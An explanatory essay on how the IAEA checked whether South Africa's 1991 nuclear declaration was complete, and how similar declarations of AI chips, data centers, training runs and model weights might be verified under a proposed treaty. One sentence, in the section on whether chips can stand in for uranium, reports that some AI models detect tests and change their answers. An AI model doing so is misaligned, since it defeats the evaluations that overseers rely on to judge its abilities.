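# Verifying that a renounced program is fully declared: South Africa's 1991 NPT accession and its AI counterparts

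## South Africa's 1991 accession and the meaning of a complete declaration

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It dismantled them in secret and joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. That autumn it gave a list of its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under the treaty. The IAEA then had to determine whether the list was complete.

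A state that joined an agreement limiting frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) would raise the same doubt about completeness with its first list of data centers, AI chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). No such agreement is in force, but outsiders can study the record of the South African case.

### Enriched uranium and the weapons made from it

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 percent of it is a lighter isotope, uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction that drives a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. It sends uranium, usually as the gas uranium hexafluoride, through a long chain of stages, each of which shifts the share of uranium-235 a little. The plant produces one stream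 richer in uranium-235 and a poorer one called depleted uranium.

South Africa's Koeberg power station runs on uranium enriched to a few percent uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). HEU makes a uranium weapon possible, though bomb designers want much higher enrichment than 20 percent. The IAEA assumes that a state could make a weapon from HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235, and calls this amount a significant quantity.

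All the HEU that South Africa produced came from the Y Plant, a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, between January 1978 and November 1989. The plant belonged to the body that became the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC). *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that in November 1979 the first device to receive a uranium core took 55 kg of HEU at 80 percent enrichment. That amount contains 44 kg of uranium-235, nearly two significant quantities. The device used the simplest known design, a gun that fires one piece of HEU into another so that together they are large enough to explode.

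Armscor, the state arms company, built the later devices. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) lists six devices, the first in 1979, the second in 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. When the program ended, Armscor had finished the HEU core and some of the other parts for a seventh. Some sources loosely say there were seven devices, including Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, although he took part in the inspections. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) also say seven in *在南非的核查*, the Chinese text of an article by three IAEA safeguards officials. Inspectors should therefore find the remains of six weapons but enough weapon uranium for seven.

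### From the decision to stop to the disclosure

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked for a study of how to dismantle the arsenal and join the NPT. He approved the plan in principle that November, and the government stopped producing weapons. The Y Plant shut down on 1 February 1990. On 26 February, de Klerk issued a written order to take apart every device, melt down the uranium and return it to the AEC. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the AEC, chaired the committee in charge of the work. Stumpf (1995) treats the date of the order as the official end of the program.

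Safety and security procedures took until July 1990, when work on the first device began. According to Barletta and Ellington, de Klerk could have the team first destroy one half of every device, which would have disarmed the country quickly, or dismantle the devices one at a time. He chose the second method, which preserved some deterrent until the last weapon was gone. Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist de Klerk had appointed to audit the work, also thought the slower pace would help the staff get used to the idea of disarmament.

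Armscor sent the melted uranium back to the AEC between 14 March and 6 September 1991. South Africa acceded to the treaty on 10 July, about eight weeks before the last of this uranium reached the AEC. Stumpf describes the dismantling as essentially complete by the end of June, so the material still to be returned was metal rather than assembled bombs. The overlap did not affect the inventory, because inspection started from a later date. On 16 September, South Africa signed its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all of a non-nuclear-weapon state's nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The agreement took effect the same day. By then, all the HEU was back at the AEC, and workers had decontaminated the Armscor buildings where the weapons had been made.

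South Africa's initial report, the first official list of its nuclear material, reached the IAEA on 30 October 1991 and gave the stock as of 30 September. (Barletta and Ellington date the report to 10 October, but the IAEA's own chronology gives 30 October.) Inspections began in November, and for almost seventeen months the inspectors worked without being officially told that there had been a weapons program.

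On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the program's documents, which officials completed on 23 March. The next day de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up. Two members of the IAEA team were at the AEC that day, still following up on questions about the inventory, and on 25 March they visited some of the main weapons facilities for the first time.

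### What the initial report contained

An initial report is an inventory of the amount, form and location of the nuclear material a state holds. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reproduces the list of locations from South Africa's initial report. Its fifteen entries include the Koeberg power station, the SAFARI-1 research reactor, plants for converting uranium and fabricating fuel, a larger enrichment plant for reactor fuel, the closed Y Plant and two waste stores. The state electricity company owned Koeberg, and the AEC owned everything else. The initial report lists HEU in several chemical forms and at several levels of enrichment.

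South Africa's declaration properly omitted some things. It did not have to include uranium ore concentrate, the "yellowcake" that the country's gold mines produce as a by-product, because full reporting starts at a later stage of processing. The list of places also left out Armscor, whose weapons buildings no longer held any HEU on 30 September. The HEU from the bombs was by then stored as ingots in an AEC vault, and South Africa presented it to the inspectors as part of its opening stock.

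The inventory could therefore be accurate and still contain no trace of a weapons program. Stumpf insists that this was lawful because the NPT's obligations begin at accession, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studied the program closely, agrees that South Africa had no duty to reveal past weapons work. The government had in any case decided in 1989 not to disclose the program before it joined. A declaration is complete if it lists everything the rules require, and these rules required material and facilities but not a history. The inspectors still needed the history, because the only way to judge whether the list included all the HEU ever produced was to work out how much the Y Plant had made.

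### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares a hundred ingots of HEU. Inspectors can count them, weigh them and measure how much uranium-235 they contain. If the results match the list, the declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is there and is as described. If the state has another ingot in a different town, the measurements of the first hundred will still match, but the declaration is incomplete because it leaves out something the state had to declare.

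The IAEA checked the correctness and completeness of South Africa's declaration separately. Its inspectors verified the declared amounts as they do for any new party. A special team of senior officials checked completeness by auditing the plants' old records, calculating whether the uranium going in matched the uranium coming out, and visiting places both on and off South Africa's list.

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's recorded conversations among former IAEA staff, the agency's former lawyer Laura Rockwood recalls how a few of them settled on the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of Hans Blix, then Director General. They argued over whether correctness already implied completeness and decided that it did not. Correctness meant that if a state said it had something, then it did. Completeness, as she remembers it,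 meant that nobody had diverted the declared material and that there was no undeclared material or activity.

The IAEA later defined the terms slightly differently. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) quotes a later IAEA footnote that puts non-diversion of declared material under correctness and only what is undeclared under completeness, a tidier division. The recollections are also loose about dates. Demetrius Perricos, who led inspections in South Africa, says the agency had already investigated completeness in North Korea before it turned to South Africa, but the South African request dates from September 1991 and the IAEA's dispute with North Korea came to a head in February 1993. The account is good evidence that the staff had to argue out the distinction, but weaker evidence of exactly when they did so.

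### Why inspectors had mostly checked correctness

The IAEA's formal task had always been wider. Its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for every comprehensive safeguards agreement, requires the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Rockwood adds in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state reported.

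For about twenty years, practice was narrower. Inspectors worked facility by facility, and although they looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, especially research reactors, they did not search the rest of the country. In the PNNL conversations, a former member of the IAEA's Iraq team explains that governments assumed a state that had signed the NPT would keep its word, so the system focused on showing that declared material stayed where it belonged. He objects to calling this the agency's failure, because member states had designed and accepted the arrangement. That seems fair about the system's design, but he also says that published sources in the late 1980s gave clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges, which are used to enrich uranium, and the agency could have read them without new powers.

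Iraq had been a party to the NPT all along, with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had access to four specific places at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center south of Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. Every part of Iraq's weapons program began there. Inspectors came twice a year, in April and November, so the Iraqis could use even the inspected buildings for something else in between. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a program that ran from extracting uranium to designing a weapon.

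South Africa, which had a past nuclear program to account for, joined the NPT at a bad time. Eight days later, on 18 July 1991, the IAEA Board of Governors met in special session with evidence of what Australia's delegate called Iraq's "extensive deception". Iraq had just shown that a declaration could be correct and still reveal little about a country's nuclear program.

### The request of September 1991

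Four days after South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member states, adopted resolution GC(XXXV)/RES/567. In the text, given in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1991), the Conference asked the Director General to put the agreement into practice early, check the "completeness of the inventory" of the country's nuclear plants and material, and present his findings within a year. The text does not include the word "correctness". Rockwood, writing more than twenty years later, quotes the request as one for "correctness and completeness", a later formula that had evidently changed how the resolution was remembered.

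Zaire proposed the resolution for the African states. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Plenary Meeting* (1992) reports that Zambia's delegate explained its aim as establishing whether South Africa was joining as a nuclear-weapon state or a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the resolution's text covered an inventory rather than weapons, South Africa could comply without answering Zambia's question, and it did not answer for a year and a half.

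The conference adopted the resolution without a vote, but its members disagreed about the law. India's delegate argued that the agency's role began only when a state asked it to safeguard something, and that the parties to the NPT were responsible for checking whether South Africa had declared everything. Brazil, supported by Argentina and Pakistan, joined the consensus but stated for the record that the request lay outside the Director General's mandate and should not set a precedent. All four countries were outside the NPT at the time and had their own reasons to limit inspectors' powers.

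Rockwood calls the objection disingenuous when states revive it today. She argues that comprehensive safeguards agreements are identical in substance, so a duty to check completeness in South Africa is a duty to check it everywhere. The wording of the model agreement favors her view. The 1991 resolution supports it less than she claims, because three delegations accepted the resolution only with a note that it did not settle other cases. The Board chose its verbs more carefully in its February 1993 resolution on North Korea, which referred to the need to "verify the correctness and assess the completeness" of that country's initial report.

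### Why no single check is enough

One reason to prefer "assess" was that inspectors can finish checking a declaration's correctness by measuring every ingot it lists, but a search for what is missing has no definite end. Blix told the Board in the 1990s that no safeguards system, however extensive, could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. He did not think this excused anyone from looking. He compared inspectors who kept to declared material to a man who looks for his key under a street lamp because it is easier to search in the light, though he admits he may have lost it elsewhere.

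The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Let *q* be the chance, before any inspection, that a state has hidden material, and *m* the chance that inspectors would miss it. If they find nothing, the chance that the state has hidden material falls to *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*). In a hypothetical case where *q* is 20 percent and *m* is 30 percent, it falls to about 7 percent. Two more searches with the same miss rate, but which fail for unrelated reasons, bring *m* down to 2.7 percent and the chance of hidden material to about 0.7 percent. However, if all three searches depend on documents from the same office, and that office forged them, the second and third add nothing and the chance stays at about 7 percent. The IAEA did not put figures like these on South Africa. The example only shows why adding a different kind of evidence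 helps more than adding more of the same kind.

Inspectors in Iraq learned the same thing from experience. The former team member in the PNNL conversations says verification gets its strength from combining the state's declaration, outside information and what inspectors find on the ground. His example is Tarmiya, a site that Iraq passed off as an electrical works. Inspectors wiped surfaces there and had the dust analyzed particle by particle. The analysis found traces of nuclear material that no electrical works would leave, and Iraq had to change its account.

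The kinds of evidence available in South Africa had different weaknesses. Measurements are precise but cover only material presented to inspectors. Plant records cover years when the enrichment plants were outside IAEA inspection, but the plants' owner wrote them. Site visits cover only the places someone thought to ask about. Former staff can explain unclear logbook entries if they are willing. Foreign intelligence may reveal an undeclared building, but it may also be wrong. Measurements at the AEC would miss an ingot hidden in another town. But the Y Plant would have used uranium and electricity to make it, so anyone hiding the ingot would also have had to alter the operating records.

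## What a state joining an AI agreement would have to declare

The safeguards rules settled what South Africa could leave off its list. Inspectors need such rules before they can call anything missing, and no governments have agreed on any for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in proposing some. The four researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, want to stop the development of AI far smarter than people, and drafted fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. They call their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

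A joining state's initial AI declaration would have to cover data centers, AI chips, computing power rented abroad, past training runs and model weights. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for training and running large models. No single office in a country is likely to know about all five, and one cut-off date will not suit them all.

### Data centers and the chips inside them

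Only two organizations owned the places on South Africa's list, so its government knew whom to ask. AI chips belong to cloud companies, universities, startups and ministries, so a government would probably have to pass a law making owners report to it before it could report to anyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an executive order of October 2023 that briefly gave the United States the beginnings of such a law by making cloud providers report very large clusters of chips. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

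For each data center, the state would declare the location, the power supply, the owner and the chips installed. The operator knows all four. Scher and colleagues leave the power supply out of their register, but it is worth declaring because the electricity company also knows it. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need 0.7 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. If a site declares 1,000 H100s but has a 10-megawatt connection, somebody should ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, since climate simulations on ordinary processors also use a lot of electricity.

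Each chip entry needs a type, a serial number and a location. Operators can usually supply these for the chips they run, but idle chips are harder to account for. A distributor may have a crate of new ones in a warehouse, a repair shop may have faulty ones, and a bankrupt startup may have sold its servers to a buyer unknown to the manufacturer. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until the inspecting body certifies its destruction, because somebody could repair it. Their definition of a cluster includes chips that are merely stored together, so a large enough crate would count as one. Resold chips are harder to trace because the manufacturer's records may end with the first buyer, and only the present owner may know where the chip is.

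The rules must also specify which processors a state has to declare. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, treats this as a political choice. The best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Exempting them and older AI chips would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but would leave a good deal of AI work outside it.

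A state would have to declare all its chips and data centers as of a single cut-off date. If it counted its sites on different days, it could move chips from a site not yet counted to one already counted, and they would appear in neither count. South Africa avoided this problem by declaring all its nuclear material as of 30 September 1991. A simple rule would cover chips in transit at the cut-off, such as requiring the sender to declare them until the recipient signs for them.

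### Computing power rented abroad

A company can train a large model without owning or importing chips by renting time in a data center in another country. It keeps the model when the rental ends, and its own government may see none of the work. The provider has good records of the job, because it already logs the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn in order to bill the customer. But Ansari points out that a customer can divide the work among several providers, each of which sees only its own part.

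Chinese AI companies have used Nvidia chips in this way without importing them. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026). Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). The rule should give the US government more information about who rents what. But it is an export control aimed at one country's companies, and it creates no list that other governments could inspect.

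In an international declaration, the host state could declare the chips, and the customer's state could declare what its companies did with them. The draft by Scher and colleagues works roughly like this for future training, since each state must report large runs by any organization in its jurisdiction before they begin. A declaration that covered only the day the agreement took effect would miss a rental that ended a week earlier, so it would have to cover a period before that date, perhaps two or three years.

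### Past training runs and model weights

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Often only the developer, which has the logs, knows the exact figure. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent way to check the figures companies report.

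A list of past training runs needs a minimum size and a starting date. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models worldwide had been trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. With that minimum, most countries would have had few or no runs to declare. A minimum of 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week, would include university projects whose logs may no longer exist.

Listing runs one by one would also miss some capable models. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a small model to imitate a large one, or enlarge a model after its first training. In each case the last run may look small because an earlier one used most of the computation. So the entry for a model should name the models it came from, including any that a foreign company trained. Ansari notes that a developer can also get around a training threshold by using the extra computation when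 the model answers questions, which a list of training runs would not show.

The declaration could list each model above the chosen size, who holds its weights and where the known copies are, as of the same date used for the chips. Listing every copy of an openly published model would be pointless, since anyone can download one. The important entries are unpublished models, and only the developer's staff can say how many copies they made. Checking for undeclared copies is a separate and much harder problem, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

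### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China, with a coalition that other states could join. A technical body would receive the declarations. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident, but a university department could.

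The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones need no approval. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. The weights of many of these models are public, and the drafters see no way to stop people using them, but they think inspectors could prevent large modifications. The limits are strict enough to prohibit a new run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and produced a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025.

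The limit on chips makes the limits on training harder to evade. Running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could therefore do a small training run without approval, but a prohibited one would take years.

Each state must hand over its register of covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. After submitting the register, a state must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Military and intelligence data centers are also covered, although inspectors may use less intrusive methods there.

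To compile the register, a government would first order every owner of a covered cluster to report it. It would then get several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare the buyers with the owners who reported. It would visit any buyer who had not reported. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the same records, mainly to see whether the state itself had withheld anything. The drafters also suggest paying people to hand in chips, including broken ones.

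Under the draft, most of the chips would be kept in a few places. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, while clusters below 1,000 would move into larger monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. This would make later inspections easier, but the move would be a government's best opportunity to hide chips, so inspectors would accompany the larger transfers.

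The draft's appendix sets earlier deadlines for larger clusters. Authorities would have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years for clusters between 16 and 100. This does not quite fit the treaty text, which requires a register of all covered clusters within 120 days. A state could meet that deadline in good faith with a list that its own officials expected to keep correcting for another twenty months. Inspectors would need a way to tell such corrections from late admissions of hidden clusters, and the draft does not provide one.

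Two other proposals from 2025 concentrate on checking and cover the list itself in less detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, considers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. That is more than a hundred times the scale at which the other draft's duties begin, and it would exempt nearly every university. The paper divides the task into verifying declared uses of chips and verifying that there are no undeclared ones, much as the IAEA came to distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. It describes six ways to do this: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

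Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centers with little loss, so they think rules must cover small sites too. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could within about five years of serious effort. Locating the chips is easier, and for this they rely partly on satellite images and intelligence to make incomplete declarations risky.

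### A sample declaration

Suppose Arvenia, an invented country with one ambitious AI company, joins such an agreement on 1 January. It counts its stock as of midnight on 31 January and must report by 1 May. The figures are made up, except for the relative speeds of the two chips.

| Item | Arvenia's entry | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial data center | Near the capital; 5 megawatts; foreign cloud company; 3,000 H100s | The operator and the electricity company |
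| University computing center | 0.3 megawatts; 400 Nvidia A100s, worth about 126 H100-equivalents | The university |
| Defense ministry site | 64 H100s; location given in confidence | The ministry |
| Warehouse | 40 faulty H100s awaiting repair | The distributor |
| Rented abroad | 1,500 H100s in a neighboring country for 90 days last autumn | The AI company and the foreign provider |
| Past training runs | One, of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on the rented chips | The AI company |
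| Model weights | The unpublished model from that run; three known copies | The AI company |

The chips in the country total 3,230 H100-equivalents. The A100 is an older chip with less than a third of the H100's speed, so a count of chips would exaggerate the university's computing power.

Inspectors can check the declared training run against the entry for rented chips. Under the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 1,500 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice what Arvenia declared. The company may have trained its model in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed and would account for nearly all of the difference, or it may have trained a second model. Inspectors could find out only from the company's logs or from the provider abroad, which has less reason to lie than the company does.

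The register that Scher and colleagues propose would contain only the first four rows. Arvenia could fill it in completely and accurately without mentioning its most capable model, just as South Africa's inventory was accurate but did not mention its bombs. This may be acceptable for an agreement that only restricts future training. But the register would be a poor basis for judging what Arvenia can already do, because it would not require a state to declare a powerful model it had secretly trained before joining.

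The commercial data center also shows why dates matter. Its 3,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just under four days. Under the draft's calendar, inspectors would be monitoring the site by day 10, which leaves time for two runs of that size after the agreement takes effect. A count of chips at the end of January would not reveal whether those runs had happened.

### Whether chips can take the place of uranium

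Everything so far assumes that inspectors can treat chips like enriched uranium, as a scarce physical ingredient that a dangerous program needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks chips are better suited to control in one respect, which is that fewer manufacturers are involved. Many steps in AI chip production have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses that is controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

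Chips are also separate objects that someone can number. Enriched uranium is a bulk material that changes form and loses a little at every stage of processing, so inspectors always have to allow for measurement error. And most countries import their AI chips. The owner of the Y Plant wrote the plant's records, but Arvenia cannot rewrite Nvidia's sales ledger. (A country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, is in more or less South Africa's position.)

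The objections are serious. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the same doubts in many of them. One is that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. Inspectors who wipe the surfaces of a room that once held AI servers will find nothing like the dust at Tarmiya. Defenders answer that big data centers can be detected by their power use and heat. That works for 10,000 chips, but the draft agreement also covers a group of 24, which is hard to detect this way because it draws only about as much power as two dozen American homes.

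A more damaging objection is that developers need less and less computation for the same result, so an agreement that started with a sensible threshold would soon have to regulate home computers. A gun-type bomb, by contrast, needs as much uranium-235 now as it did in 1979. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, and they accept that the cluster size inspectors have to watch falls with it. On that estimate, about 5 H100s could do after one year what 16 do today, and fewer than 2 could after two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a later estimate of about sixfold a year, which would bring the number below one H100 within two years.

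The drafters respond by proposing to ban research that makes training more efficient. This is consistent, but it shifts the hardest part of verification from objects that inspectors can count to the work of thousands of researchers, many of whom need little more than a laptop and a whiteboard. Belfield concedes more directly that large gains in efficiency or in training across scattered sites would make his proposals much less compelling. He wrote that in 2024, assuming that ever larger computing budgets would continue to drive progress.

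Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects to the analogy on other grounds. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, which bear directly on whether a state could make a bomb. There is no comparable measure of what an AI model can do. Tests may reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, and some models detect tests and change their answers.

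Supporters of chip controls can reply that inspectors would count chips and calculate FLOP instead of measuring ability. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict them before training. Governments would still face the problem of judging ability when they chose the FLOP threshold. The IAEA can give a reason for 25 kg of uranium-235, whereas 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess about algorithms that keep changing.

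AI companies are arguing over the same gap. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

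Chips look usable as something to count but weak as a measure of danger, while uranium-235 serves fairly well as both. Hatz would still keep the comparison, because knowing exactly where a nuclear method fails is useful to anyone designing a new one. She also cites a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper, argues that states could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level they have handled before by focusing on hardware and preparing early. Neither argument helps much with model weights, because a state can destroy every chip it declared and still keep the model, which has no parallel with uranium.

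### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no state is required to give another a list of its data centers, chips or models. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its subjects include disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

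The nearest thing to a signed commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed. Ten days later President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

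Scher and colleagues sketched smaller steps that might come first. In one, which would precede any limits on training, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centers. Neither side would hand over weights or algorithms.

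## Fifteen years of plant records and the uranium balance

When inspectors reached South Africa in November 1991, they had to work out how much HEU the Y Plant had made since 1978. If it had made more than South Africa declared, someone would have to account for the rest.

The team estimated production in two ways. It compared the uranium that had gone into the plant with the uranium that had come out, which is known as a material balance. It also calculated how much HEU the machinery could have made in the time it ran. Both methods relied on records the plant's owner had written, so the team also had to check that the records were genuine.

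### Records that happened to survive

The AEC first offered the Y Plant's operating records. The IAEA team considered these insufficient, and the AEC agreed to add the plant's accounts and its electricity consumption from 1980 onward. It also provided the records of the Z Plant, the larger plant that made reactor fuel, and a history of all flows of nuclear material, including imports. There was too much to read closely, so the team checked entries at random for consistency, then studied the periods in which production had risen, fallen or stopped.

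Comprehensive safeguards agreements require a state to keep its records for at least five years, but many of the AEC's went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had thrown out everything older than five years, the inspectors would have had no records from before late 1986 and would have known almost nothing about the first nine of the twelve years in which the plant made HEU. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos calls it lucky that the South Africans "hadn't followed the rules", though the rules allowed them to keep records for longer.

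### The two equations

An enrichment plant sorts uranium without creating or destroying any. Whatever goes in must come out as product or waste, unless it stays in the equipment or escapes. The same is true of the uranium-235 taken on its own. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, expresses this as two equations, given here in simpler notation:

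Total uranium: *F* = *H* + *L* + *T*

Uranium-235: *fF* = *hH* + *lL* + *tT*

Each capital letter is a weight of uranium, and the matching small letter is the share of it that is uranium-235. *F* is the feed, which at the Y Plant was natural uranium from South African mines and, until 1979, from abroad, except for a short period when the operators fed in depleted uranium. *H* is the HEU. *L* is low-enriched uranium, such as the material the plant made in 1986 for four test fuel assemblies at Koeberg. *T* is the depleted uranium, or tails.

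The feed contained 0.711 percent uranium-235 and the Koeberg material 3.25 percent. The enrichment of the HEU varied from batch to batch and averaged 68 percent. The AEC estimated that the tails averaged 0.456 percent. Cochran's equations leave out uranium that stuck to the pipes or leaked away, and the inspectors had to add these losses to the right-hand side.

Suppose a simplified plant produces 990 kg of HEU at an average enrichment of 68 percent and nothing else. It loses no uranium, and its tails contain 0.4 percent uranium-235. The two equations then determine the amounts of feed and tails. These figures are illustrative and do not describe the real plant.

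| Illustration | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feed | 215.2 tonnes | 0.711% | 1,530 kg |
| HEU | 0.99 tonnes | 68% | 673 kg |
| Depleted uranium | 214.2 tonnes | 0.4% | 857 kg |

The depleted uranium is useless for a bomb, but it contains more uranium-235 than the HEU because there is over 200 times as much of it. If its true share of uranium-235 were 0.41 percent instead of 0.40, it would contain another 21 kg, which is close to one significant quantity (25 kg). An inspector who wants to be sure that no bomb's worth is missing therefore has to know the average uranium-235 content of 214 tonnes of depleted uranium to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

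### What the balance showed in 1992

Nobody had measured the real plant's tails nearly that well. Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council in the United States, obtained the South African estimate of their weight, 370,643 kg. The AEC published the uncertainty in their average content, a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points.

A tonne of natural uranium contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, and on the AEC's estimate a tonne of tails contained 4.56 kg. So enrichment had removed about 2.55 kg for each tonne of tails. Across 371 tonnes that comes to 945 kg, and on these figures the HEU could contain no more uranium-235 than that. Cochran subtracted the tails left over from starting up the plant and from making reactor fuel, and concluded that the remaining HEU should contain about 758 kg of uranium-235.

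The AEC estimated the uncertainty in the balance at plus or minus 526 kg of uranium-235 (two standard deviations), more than two thirds as large as the result itself. The 526 kg equals 21 significant quantities, or enough for about twelve cores like the first one South Africa made. If the balance had been the only test, South Africa could have hidden a second arsenal without being detected.

The AEC's managers had measured the HEU and low-enriched uranium carefully because these were valuable. They thought depleted uranium was worth little, so they had no formal system for checking its measurements. The AEC stored it in cylinders, more than 270 of them according to Stumpf and some 600 according to Cochran. Workers had filled a typical cylinder in five or six layers at different times, while the uranium-235 left in the tails varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent, so a sample from one layer would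 be a poor guide to the others. Getting a representative sample would require heating the cylinder until its contents melted and mixed, and Stumpf confirms that the AEC had not done this.

These errors do the most harm when many cylinders share them. Suppose the AEC had sampled 270 equal cylinders separately and each result was wrong by about 0.071 percentage points in a random direction. Most of the errors would cancel, leaving the total wrong by only about 16 kg of uranium-235. But if a clerk enters the same assumed value for months, the record for every cylinder filled in those months is wrong in the same direction.

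The Z Plant's balance also had a discrepancy. Inspectors gave it lower priority because the plant made only low-enriched uranium, and returned to it after September 1993. *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, the Spanish text of an article by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, explains that the accounts for one period used inaccurate nominal values for the tails, while the operating records for the same period showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails store. Inspectors sampled the stored cylinders, found that the operating records were more accurate, and corrected the accounts, which essentially removed the discrepancy.

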